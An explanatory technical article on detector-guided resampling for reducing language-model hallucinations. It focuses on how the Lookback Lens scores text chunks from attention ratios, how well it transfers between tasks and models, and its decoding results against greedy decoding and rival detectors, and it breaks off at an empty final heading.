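# Detector-guided resampling of text chunks during decoding

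## How a model can choose its text chunk by chunk

Detector-guided resampling is a method for reducing hallucinations, the plausible but false or unsupported statements that language models produce. As a model writes, the method draws several possible continuations every few words or at the end of each sentence, scores each with a hallucination detector and keeps the best-scoring one. The detector is a separate model or formula that estimates how likely a stretch of text is to contain a hallucination. The language model doesn't need retraining. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version, whose detector bases its scores on how much the model attends to its source text.

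### Tokens, sampling and attention

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding method is the rule for choosing the next token from these probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding, as *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) defines it, always chooses the most probable token. It cannot supply alternatives because it always continues the same text in the same way.

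Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Two settings control how far the draws stray from the most likely token. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities, and raising it flattens them. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 78, 20 and 2% at temperature 0.5. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats greedy decoding as the extreme case, with all the probability on a single token. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 1, setting p to 0.9 removes the 10% token and raises the other two to about 67 and 33%.

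Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each position in a text to the positions before it. An attention head is one small unit of that mechanism. At every step, it distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and tokens with more weight contribute more to its output. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the Meta model on which Chuang and colleagues trained their detector, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. The heads' weights record how much each new token drew on a supplied document and how much on the model's own earlier words.

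### Two kinds of hallucination

A contextual hallucination is a statement that the source text given to the model does not support. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was given an article with the right facts, but its summary included a sum, "$100m (£64m)", that appears nowhere in the article.

A closed-book hallucination is a false statement that a model makes from its stored knowledge, without a source text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

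The difference matters for resampling because a detector can compare a candidate with the correct content when there is a source. Without one, if the model never learned the fact, resampling may only produce more guesses. A person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and one right one. Kalai and colleagues also mention an older division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. The two divisions do not match exactly, because a detail that the source neither states nor contradicts is a contextual hallucination but not an intrinsic one.

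Newer models still produce both kinds. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models of that period when working from a source text, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For closed-book questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports the lowest rates for Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this rate is the share it answered wrongly, so it measures how often the model guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know. The most accurate model on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly.

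### The loop

A chunk is the text that the system chooses in one step, which can be a fixed number of tokens, a phrase or a sentence. Candidates are continuations sampled from the same point in the text, and k is the number of candidates.

1. Sample k candidates, independently of one another, from the prompt and the text so far.
2. Score each candidate with the detector.
3. Keep the candidate with the best score and discard the rest.
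4. Append it to the text and return to step 1, until the text ends.

The system keeps the candidate chunk C that maximises D(x, y, C), where x is the prompt, y is the text so far, and D is a score that is higher when a hallucination is less likely. It then appends C to y.

Suppose a model is summarizing an article about a bridge that opened in 1932, and has written "The bridge opened" so far. Three candidates for the next chunk might be "in 1932", "in 1923" and "to cheering crowds". If the article doesn't mention crowds, it supports only the first. A good detector gives that candidate the highest score, and the model continues from "The bridge opened in 1932".

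Systems differ mainly in where a chunk ends and what text the detector scores. Chuang and colleagues drew eight candidates of eight tokens each in their main experiment. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) used whole sentences as chunks for models that describe images, in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*. They drew up to 30 candidates for each sentence and scored each one together with the caption so far. They chose sentences because text that stops mid-word or mid-phrase can get a low score just for being unfinished.

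The loop never goes back to change a chunk it has already chosen. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure with scorers for qualities such as helpfulness, and searched only one step ahead because deeper search with a large model takes too much computation. A chunk can therefore be true and still lead into a sentence that the model cannot finish truthfully.

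### Between single tokens and whole answers

Scorers can also steer a text token by token. In 2021 Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, multiplied the model's probability for each possible next token by a classifier's forecast that the finished text would have some desired property, then rescaled the products to add up to 1:

P(token | text so far, property) ∝ P(property | text so far + token) × P(token | text so far)

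They trained the classifier on beginnings of texts, each labelled by whether the complete text had the desired property. To save time, they considered only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. They tested the method on rhyme and metre in couplets, topic, and formality in translation. Hallucination is harder to handle this way because one token seldom settles whether a statement is true. For example, "19" could begin either the right year for the bridge or a wrong one. A detector that uses attention patterns cannot rank single tokens at all because, as Chuang and colleagues point out, every possible next token shares the same pattern, and the patterns diverge only over several tokens.

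Best-of-N is at the other end, using the same loop with a chunk as long as the answer. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) describes it as sampling N complete answers, scoring each and returning the one with the highest score. The scorer can use the full text, but the system must accept or reject each answer as a whole, even if it mixes good and bad sentences. If an answer has five sentences and each is independently free of hallucination 70% of the time, only about 17% of complete answers are free of it throughout. When a system picks sentence by sentence, each candidate sentence has a 70% chance of being free of hallucination. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when rewards add up over the parts of a text, choosing among complete blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer.

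In experiments, choosing among a few candidates per chunk has matched or beaten choosing among many more complete outputs, but not for every reward. On image captions, Mañas and colleagues got fewer hallucinated objects from five candidates per sentence than from 30 complete captions. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a reward instead of a hallucination score, reports a higher worst-case reward on 1,024 conversational prompts from four candidates per 16-token block than from the best of 16 complete answers. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded only length, six candidates per block did about as well as 50 complete replies. But when they rewarded helpful and harmless replies, or good summaries, best-of-N on complete answers did better, and shorter blocks generally did worse than longer ones.

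The quality of the scorer is a plausible reason. On test data, the scorers that Mudgal and colleagues trained for unfinished text picked the reply that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model. Helpfulness is hard to predict from a fragment, unlike length. Hallucination probably falls somewhere in between, because a wrong date is visible as soon as it is written, while a misleading summary becomes visible only later. A chunk should be long enough to contain something that a detector can check, but otherwise there is reason to keep it short.

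Part of that reason is convenience, since a reader can see the first chunk while best-of-N is still finishing all its drafts. The larger part is that one error leads to more. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. The models made these claims because they fit the earlier text, even though ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%, when asked about them separately.

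Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect across the Qwen3 family of models. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71, but the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one was lower, at 29% compared with 74% in the smallest model. Hard topics could explain some of the clustering, but it persisted in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. An intervention applied only between an unsupported claim and the next one also prevented 21 to 60% of the follow-on errors.

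Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Its scores were 28 to 34% lower on follow-on errors than on the first error of a run. A detector of this type is most likely to catch the first error, which is where chunk-by-chunk selection applies it.

### Always-on and triggered resampling

Always-on resampling draws several candidates for every chunk. Triggered resampling draws one and draws again only if the detector flags it, which can greatly reduce computation when most chunks are sound. Both methods use the detector to rank candidates, but triggered resampling also needs a threshold score below which a chunk counts as suspect. A hallucination that scores above the threshold goes into the text without being compared with other candidates.

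Accept-or-retry rules also exist for complete answers. Kalayci and colleagues keep sampling until the best score passes a threshold. They set the threshold roughly where the expected gain from one more sample just justifies the compute it takes. They matched the reward of best-of-N with 15 to 35% fewer generations on average.

A candidate chunk is clean if it contains no hallucination, whatever its score, and accepted if the detector passes it. Suppose 30 of 100 chunks contain hallucinations, and a detector flags 20 of those 30 along with 7 of the 70 clean ones. It accepts the other 73, but 10 of them contain hallucinations. A system using this detector could therefore output only accepted chunks, and about one in seven would still contain a hallucination. Plain always-on resampling has no accepted category, because it keeps the highest-scoring of the k candidates, however low that score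 is.

### What decides whether the loop works

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random clean item above a random hallucinated one, with ties counting half. Suppose three clean chunks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two hallucinated ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The clean chunk scores higher in five of the six possible clean-hallucinated pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ordering gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is a natural measure for always-on resampling but an incomplete one for triggered resampling, which does depend on a threshold.

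Even as a measure of ranking, AUROC can overstate how well a detector will work inside the loop. Researchers usually compute it over items pooled from many texts, so a detector can score well partly by telling hard texts from easy ones. That ability doesn't help in the loop, where all candidates share the same source and opening words. Comparing two responses to the same input is closer to the real task. Mañas and colleagues tested their hallucination scorer this way. It rated the better response higher in 82% of pairs held out from its own training collections, but in 68% of pairs from a different dataset.

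The outcome of the loop depends on how often the model produces a clean candidate, how well the detector ranks the candidates, and how many of them the system draws. The first limits how well the loop can do. Chuang and colleagues note that their detector cannot correct an error if none of the eight candidates is right. Drawing more candidates raises coverage, the chance that at least one is clean. For correct answers to whole problems, the *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes coverage as rising log-linearly with the number of samples. But the detector still has to find the clean candidate. If its scores are unrelated to the truth, the highest-scoring of eight candidates is no more likely to be clean than a single draw.

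## How the Lookback Lens scores a chunk from attention weights

The Lookback Lens is a linear classifier that takes only attention weights as input. Chuang and colleagues built it because they hypothesized that contextual hallucinations are related to how much a model attends to its source compared with its own recent output.

### From attention weights to a score

At each step, the detector divides the earlier tokens into the N tokens of the prompt, which includes the source text, and the t − 1 tokens that the model has generated so far. For each attention head, it then computes the average weight per token in each group, and from these the lookback ratio:

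A(source) = total weight on source tokens / N

A(generated) = total weight on generated tokens / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(generated))

Suppose the source has 400 tokens, the model has written 20, and one head puts 0.8 of its weight on the source and 0.2 on the generated text. The average weights per token are 0.8/400 = 0.002 and 0.2/20 = 0.01, so the ratio is 0.002/0.012, or about 0.17. Most of the weight is on the source, but an average source token gets a fifth as much as an average generated one. If the split changes to 0.96 and 0.04, the averages become 0.0024 and 0.002, and the ratio rises to 0.55. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5, however long the source is.

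With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, each step yields a list of 1,024 ratios, one per head. For a chunk of eight tokens, the detector averages the eight lists head by head into one list, v. Logistic regression then turns v into an estimated probability that the chunk is clean:

P(clean) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w · v + b

The vector w holds one learned weight per head, and b is a learned constant. A toy detector with two heads might have weights of 4 and −3, and b = −0.5. A candidate with average ratios of 0.6 and 0.3 then has z = 2.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.0 and a score of 0.73. A candidate with ratios of 0.3 and 0.5 has z = −0.8 and a score of 0.31, so guided decoding would keep the first. The real detector has 1,025 learned numbers, which Chuang and colleagues fitted on an ordinary processor with a standard software library.

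*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token affects the attention weights only from the next step on. Under the formula above, the last token of a chunk therefore does not affect that chunk's score, and a wrong year in that position would go unnoticed. *AggTruth* suggests describing each token by the weights from the following step instead.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the model is using the article. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) studies attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of weight regardless of their meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest sink was nearly always in the prompt, and was typically the marker that opens the text. In the example above, 0.7 of the 0.8 on the source could be on that marker, and the ratio would still be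 0.17. Training can reduce the influence of heads that behave this way, but the ratio itself is the same whether the weight is on a sink or on a relevant sentence.

### Training data and labels

Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on mistakes that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat made naturally. Using greedy decoding, the model summarized 1,000 news articles from CNN/DM and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with a document containing the answer, placed between two irrelevant ones. The team avoided HaluEval, an existing dataset that pairs hallucinations written by GPT-3.5 with clean text written by people, because a classifier might learn to tell the writers apart instead of detecting hallucinations. They also argued that attention weights are more meaningful when the model generated the text itself.

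GPT-4o compared each response with the source and a reference answer, labelled it correct or incorrect, and listed the exact phrases that were wrong. It labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. The team estimated that this labelling cost about $28.

Three people then reviewed each verdict for a sample of 70 summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC articles, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o in 68 cases. For 50 answers to Natural Questions, the majority agreed in 47. The reviewers could see GPT-4o's verdicts when judging at least the summaries, which may have encouraged agreement. Matys and colleagues also used GPT-4o for labelling and had an expert annotate 75 samples. The agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The labels are therefore good but contain some errors.

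The boundaries of a hallucination are unknown during decoding, so the detector has to work on chunks of fixed length. Chuang and colleagues slid an eight-token window over every response, one token at a time, and labeled a window hallucinated if it overlapped any phrase that GPT-4o had marked as a hallucination. A single wrong token can therefore cause eight windows to be labeled hallucinated, even if the other seven tokens in each are correct. The team also ran an easier test on predefined spans, where the hallucinated examples are the marked phrases and the clean examples are either entirely clean responses or the text before the first marked phrase and after the last.

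### Detection scores

Chuang and colleagues compared the Lookback Lens mainly with probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The probes used the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the 4,096 numbers that represent a token after each layer. Each detector was trained on one task, either summarization or question answering, and tested on held-out data from that task and on the other task. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with ranges covering both training tasks and, for the probes, three layers.

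| Detector | Windows, same task | Windows, other task | Predefined spans, same task | Predefined spans, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3–87.1 | 66.0–66.1 | 88.8–91.2 | 82.0–85.3 |
| Hidden-state probes | 94.8–97.4 | 56.1–59.4 | 82.5–92.0 | 79.4–84.7 |

On windows, the probes were much better on the task they were trained on but fell close to chance on the other, while the Lookback Lens lost less. An AUROC of 66% still means that a random hallucinated window outscores a random clean one about a third of the time. An entailment model from the company Vectara, which judges whether one passage follows from another, scored 57.1% on windows from summaries and 61.8% on windows from answers. It was trained on about 731,000 examples, but eight tokens often don't form a complete statement for it to judge.

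The probes' same-task scores are suspicious because they are higher on windows than on predefined spans, although windows should be harder to classify. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from one response end up in both the training and test data, a classifier with 4,096 inputs can score well by memorizing passages.

Later results are consistent with this explanation. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) used the same responses and labels but kept the training and test texts separate. They also scored single tokens instead of windows, which may account for part of the difference. The hidden-state probes scored 67 to 73%, and the Lookback Lens 71 to 74%, depending on the dataset and how they tuned it. Under these conditions, the probes' large lead on familiar tasks disappeared.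 Frasca and colleagues' own detector, a neural network that treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them, scored highest, at about 75% on both datasets.

How well the Lookback Lens transfers to another task depends on the direction. Three teams have measured this with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Test | Trained on answers, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on answers |
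|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, eight-token windows | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Frasca and colleagues, single tokens | 68.6 | 62.0 |
| Matys and colleagues, eight-token windows | 64.3 and 68.1 | 52.3 and 52.1 |

Matys and colleagues tested on two datasets in each direction, so their row has pairs of scores. Detectors trained on answers have transferred well to summaries. But Matys and colleagues found almost no transfer from summaries to answers, either after retraining the detector or with the classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released, which scored 50.6%. This matters for guided decoding because Chuang and colleagues used a detector trained only on summaries to guide answers to Natural Questions.

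Matys and colleagues suggest that the detector is sensitive to the wording of the prompt because it counts attention to the instructions and the question as attention to the source. Their alternative adds up each head's weight on the supplied passage. It scored 72.4% and 66.0% on the two sets of answers when trained on summaries.

### Positive and negative heads

A head with a positive learned weight raises the clean score when it attends more to the source, as the hypothesis predicts, while a head with a negative weight raises it when it attends more to the generated text. When LLaMA-2-7B-Chat added the unsupported detail "and in Germany in the 14th century" to one answer, the ratios of the strongest positive heads fell and those of the strongest negative heads rose slightly.

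Heads with positive weights and heads with negative weights both contribute to the detector's accuracy. Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector with only some of the heads and tested its transfer between tasks on predefined spans. With the 100 heads that had the largest weights, positive or negative, it scored 82.8% when trained on answers and tested on summaries, and 81.1% in the other direction. With all 1,024 heads, it scored 85.3% and 82.0%. It scored only 75.4% and 74.4% with the 100 most positive heads, and 74.4% and 73.0% with the 100 most negative. The team conjectures that positive heads tie the text to the source, while negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written, but they did not test this by changing the heads' behaviour.

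The signal is also spread across layers. When the team used four layers at a time, groups within layers 13 to 20 of the 32 worked best, scoring 78 to 81%. The first four layers scored 64 to 70% and the last four 66 to 71%. No group of four did as well as all 32 layers together.

Some heads can still be removed. Chuang and colleagues tried only small subsets, up to about a tenth of the heads. Using their own attention features, Matys and colleagues usually got the best results with at least about half of the heads, though 10 to 20% were enough for some tasks. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses lookback ratios as one input to a larger detector. It keeps the heads whose ratios differ most between positive and negative training examples, and reports that this preserves performance with far fewer inputs.

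### Moving the detector to another model

A trained detector takes its inputs in a fixed order, with each weight belonging to a particular head. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, which have no obvious pairing with the 1,024 in the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues ran both models over the same texts, written by the 7B model, and recorded every head's ratios. They then used linear regression to predict each of the 7B model's ratios from all 1,600 of the larger model's. With this mapping, the 7B detector can score the 13B model's chunks without new hallucination labels.

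On eight-token windows, the mapped detector scored 58.8 to 62.4%, just below the 60.4 to 63.7% of a detector trained directly on the 13B model. This small gap is weak evidence that the mapping works well, because the directly trained detector also scored poorly. On predefined spans, the mapped detector scored 73.5 to 80.6%, well below the directly trained detector's 84.0 to 93.3%.

The two LLaMA models are closely related, and transfer between less similar models is harder. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaMA-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Head 13 in layer 30, for example, had a ratio near the maximum in one model and near zero in the other.

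For each of six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, they then trained detectors on the other five and tested them on that one. The data came from RAGTruth, a benchmark of text written from supplied sources. The Lookback Lens averaged 51.5%, close to guessing. Matching heads across the models first raised this to 57.1%, still below the 59.8% of a simple baseline that uses the model's own token probabilities. LEMON, a network designed to ignore the order of heads within a layer, reached 69.4%. In practice, a Lookback Lens for a new model needs either new labels or a mapping from a closely related model.

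### Newer models and rival detectors

The Lookback Lens remains competitive with other attention-based detectors when it has labels for the model and task it is used on. Binkowski and colleagues trained and tested it on four newer models, from Llama-3.2-3B to the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, using seven benchmarks. Its AUROC ranged from 74 to 88%, usually within three points of the best detector. SinkProbe, the Binkowski group's detector, measures how strongly attention collects on a few tokens and came first in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

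These scores are for complete answers, so they don't show how well the detector would judge an eight-token chunk. Most of the benchmarks supply no source text, so "attention to the source" there means attention to the question. The scores do show that the ratios carry information about errors other than contextual hallucinations. The comparison did not include hidden-state probes.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) compared the two types of detector in *A Single Direction of Truth*, and the hidden-state probe clearly did better. They gave a Gemma-2 model a source followed by text from another model, and had each detector judge whether the last sentence was hallucinated. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags. On news summaries, the probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 and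 the Lookback Lens scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower. On stories that ended in a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut, the probe scored 0.75 and the Lookback Lens 0.48.

The Lookback Lens may be weak at detecting contradictions of this kind, since a model can attend closely to a passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The test also put the Lookback Lens at a disadvantage because the model whose attention it measured had not written the text. But the hallucinations were generated deliberately, and O'Neill and colleagues warn that such text may contain patterns that make detection easier than it would be in practice.

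*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of detectors, does not include the Lookback Lens. It tested 16 detectors on complete responses from two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. On RAGTruth, classifiers trained on hidden states scored highest for all four models, at 70 to 84%. On XSum summaries, they scored highest for three of the four, but no detector exceeded 70%. Each trained detector had training examples from the dataset it was tested on, so these results provide little evidence of how well detectors transfer between tasks, which was the Lookback Lens's original advantage.

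The detector also needs the full attention weights at every step, so it works only with models whose internals are accessible. Matys and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention faster, doesn't make those weights available.

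## Decoding with the Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues present guided decoding as a preliminary use of their detector and a test of its robustness. Most of the evidence about guided decoding comes from their experiments on two LLaMA-2 models.

### Why the detector needs chunks

The detector cannot rank single tokens because a language model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next token. If the text so far is "The bridge opened in", the lookback ratios are the same whether the next token begins the right year or a wrong one. Yang and Klein's token-by-token method doesn't have this problem because its classifier takes the tokens themselves as input.

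The ratios start to differ one step later, when the model processes the token it has just chosen. In a chunk of eight tokens, the first list of ratios is therefore identical for all candidates, and the other seven can differ. The detector averages the eight lists and takes a weighted sum, so the shared list adds the same amount to every candidate's total and doesn't affect which one scores highest. In a chunk of four tokens, only three lists can differ. Candidates that open with the same words share even more lists.

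The last token of a chunk has no effect on that chunk's score. It affects the first list of ratios in the next chunk, but all the new candidates share that list, so an error in the last position never counts directly against any candidate.

### The algorithm and its settings

In the main experiment, the model sampled eight candidate chunks of eight tokens each, at temperature 0.9 with top-p sampling at 0.95. The detector scored each chunk from its averaged lookback ratios, and the highest-scoring one was added to the text. This repeated until the model produced an end-of-text token or reached the maximum length.

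These settings keep the sampling probabilities close to the model's own. At temperature 0.9, three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% would have about 62.5, 29 and 8.5%, and top-p sampling would keep all three. The candidate chunks can therefore differ considerably, which the method needs because the detector selects among them.

The team used one detector, trained on eight-token windows from CNN/DM summaries, for every task in this experiment. XSum therefore involved new articles but the same task, summarization, while question answering and conversation were new tasks.

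### An invented sum of money

*Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026) shows some of the candidates and scores behind one XSum summary. The source article reports that Beyoncé had the "biggest year of her career", playing 95 shows and bringing in an average of $2.4m per city, and that Taylor Swift came second on the *Forbes* list with an estimated $64m. Greedy decoding gave Beyoncé's earnings as the invented "$100m (£64m)" quoted earlier.

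Guided decoding had the following options at two points in its summary. The three opening candidates all begin with "According to Forbes, Beyonce".

| Point in the summary | Candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "had the biggest year of her career in terms" | 0.99 |
| Opening | "came in first place on their list of highest" | 0.97 |
| Opening | "earned an estimated $30m (£" | 0.65 |
| After the city average | ", thanks to endorsement deals and her surprise album" (then a start on Taylor Swift) | 0.94 |
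| After the city average | "and earning an estimated $80m overall. Endorsement deals" | 0.12 |
| After the city average | "and earning an estimated $100m overall." | 0.05 |

The decoder chose the highest-scoring candidate both times, and the summary included the figure of $2.4m per city but no invented total. One opening candidate is 13 words long, so this run must have used chunks of more than eight tokens.

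The opening also shows why ranking can succeed where a threshold would fail. The candidate with "$30m" scored 0.65, so a system that rejected only chunks below 0.5 would have accepted it. Guided decoding did not select it because other candidates scored higher.

But the guided summary leaves out the main news, at least in the part that Chuang prints. The greedy summary correctly stated that Beyoncé topped the list. The candidate that would have led to the same statement scored 0.02 lower than a vaguer one. The detector estimates whether the source supports a chunk, not how important the chunk is. The XSum evaluation has the same gap, because GPT-4o judged only whether the article supported everything in a summary. A method could therefore improve its score by writing safer summaries that cover less, and the main results wouldn't reveal this because they don't measure coverage.

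### Results against greedy decoding

Chuang and colleagues used three benchmarks. For XSum, GPT-4o labeled each of 1,000 summaries true or false. For Natural Questions, a response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. This is a looser test of hallucination, since a response could pass while also containing an unsupported detail.

The third benchmark was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. GPT-3.5 wrote the first reply in each conversation, and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote the second. GPT-4 rated overall quality from 1 to 10. GPT-4o separately rated how faithful the second reply was to the conversation so far, using 50 general questions. All the guided runs in the table used eight candidates of eight tokens each.

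| Decoding method | XSum, % correct | Natural Questions, % correct | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 | 5.10 |
| Vectara entailment model | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Entailment model trained on the team's own data | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Hidden-state probe, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 | 5.49 | 4.91 |
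| Hidden-state probe, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| Hidden-state probe, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 5.65 | 5.16 |

On XSum, the Lookback Lens reduced the number of faulty summaries from 510 to 414. The 9.6% reduction that the paper highlights is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 18.8%. Even with guidance, about two in five summaries still contained claims the article didn't support.

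On Natural Questions, guidance raised the number of correct answers from 1,890 to 1,970 out of 2,655, based on the unrounded scores that Chuang and colleagues published with their code. On MT-Bench, faithfulness rose by 0.19 and quality stayed the same. The team had expected no improvement in quality because that rating also depends on factors such as creativity and detail. The unchanged rating is some evidence that guidance didn't make the replies less useful, but it doesn't show whether guidance affects how much summaries cover.

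The Vectara model did about as well as the Lookback Lens, but it was trained on far more data. An entailment model trained on the same small dataset as the Lookback Lens led to worse XSum summaries than greedy decoding. The hidden-state probes didn't improve results on XSum either, but they did on Natural Questions.

### Chunks of 4, 8 and 16 tokens

The team repeated the XSum and Natural Questions runs with shorter and longer chunks. The table gives the percentage correct, with a range for the three hidden-state probes.

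| Detector | XSum, 4 tokens | XSum, 8 | XSum, 16 | Natural Questions, 4 tokens | Natural Questions, 8 | Natural Questions, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| Vectara entailment model | 57.3 | 59.0 | 62.1 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Hidden-state probes | 47.2–48.9 | 47.5–48.9 | 47.1–51.2 | 72.6–75.0 | 73.0–73.9 | 72.5–74.1 |

Every Lookback Lens run beat greedy decoding, so Chuang and colleagues conclude that the chunk size needs little tuning. That is reasonable for Natural Questions, but on XSum four-token chunks produced less than half the gain of eight-token chunks. This may be partly because a four-token chunk has only three steps at which the candidates' attention can differ.

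The entailment model improved steadily on XSum as chunks got longer, presumably because a longer chunk is more likely to contain a complete statement. With 16-token chunks it reached 62.1%, the best XSum result in these experiments. The two detectors are about equal on XSum only at the chunk size of the main experiment, and the entailment model is about four points ahead at the other two sizes.

The chunk size affects how often the detector chooses among candidates, but not how many tokens the model samples. A 64-token text involves 16 choices with four-token chunks and four with 16-token chunks. With eight candidates, the model samples eight tokens for each one it keeps, whatever the chunk size. Chuang and colleagues never varied the number of candidates, so their experiments can't show whether two or four would have been enough, or whether 16 would have done better.

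### The 13-billion-parameter model

Chuang and colleagues also guided LLaMA-2-13B-Chat with either a detector trained on its own attention or the 7B model's detector and the mapping between heads. For Natural Questions, they tried detectors trained on summaries and detectors trained on about 2,500 separate questions from the same dataset.

| Method | XSum, trained on summaries | Natural Questions, trained on questions | Natural Questions, trained on summaries |
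|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 52.9 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Detector from the 13B model | 57.9 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| Detector mapped from the 7B model | 56.1 | 76.4 | 73.7 |

The Vectara model scored 59.6% on XSum and 74.4% on Natural Questions. On XSum, the mapped detector gained 3.2 points, a third of what guidance gained on the 7B model. Even the 13B model's own detector gained only 5.0 points. The gains are probably smaller partly because the detectors are less accurate on the 13B model's eight-token windows.

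Moving a detector to a new model and a new task together brought no significant improvement. With the mapped detector trained on summaries, the new model scored 73.7% on Natural Questions, slightly below greedy decoding. The team attributes this to the larger difference between the training and test data. A detector trained on the target task did better, even though it came from the smaller model. For question answering, using training labels from the same task seems to matter more than using labels from the same model.

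### How much of this could be chance

All these scores come from single runs because the team had limited computing power. According to the notes published with the code, results may vary with random sampling and GPT-4o's judgments.

The size of the samples gives a rough idea of the error. If the greedy and guided XSum results are treated as independent samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is:

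√(0.490 × 0.510 / 1,000 + 0.586 × 0.414 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The gain of 9.6 points is more than four times its standard error, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The true standard error is probably smaller because both methods summarized the same articles, but calculating it would require the verdict on each article.

The other gains are less certain. On Natural Questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the 3.0-point gain has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.4. Differences between chunk sizes on that benchmark are no larger than the standard error. On the 13B model, the mapped detector's 3.2-point gain on XSum is only about 1.4 standard errors. For MT-Bench, if ratings have a standard deviation of two points across questions, the difference between the means of two independent sets of 50 has a standard error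 of 0.4. That is twice the observed gain in faithfulness, although pairing the questions would reduce the standard error.

A second team, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported similar results in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, which compares Lookback Lens decoding with their own method of editing the attention weights directly. They report 58.3% for the Lookback Lens on XSum, close to the original 58.6%, which suggests that they ran it again. Their 74.2% on Natural Questions is weaker support. They state that they sampled 1,000 questions, yet their greedy and guided scores both match the original results on 2,655 questions to the last reported digit, so they may have copied those figures.

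### The missing random pick

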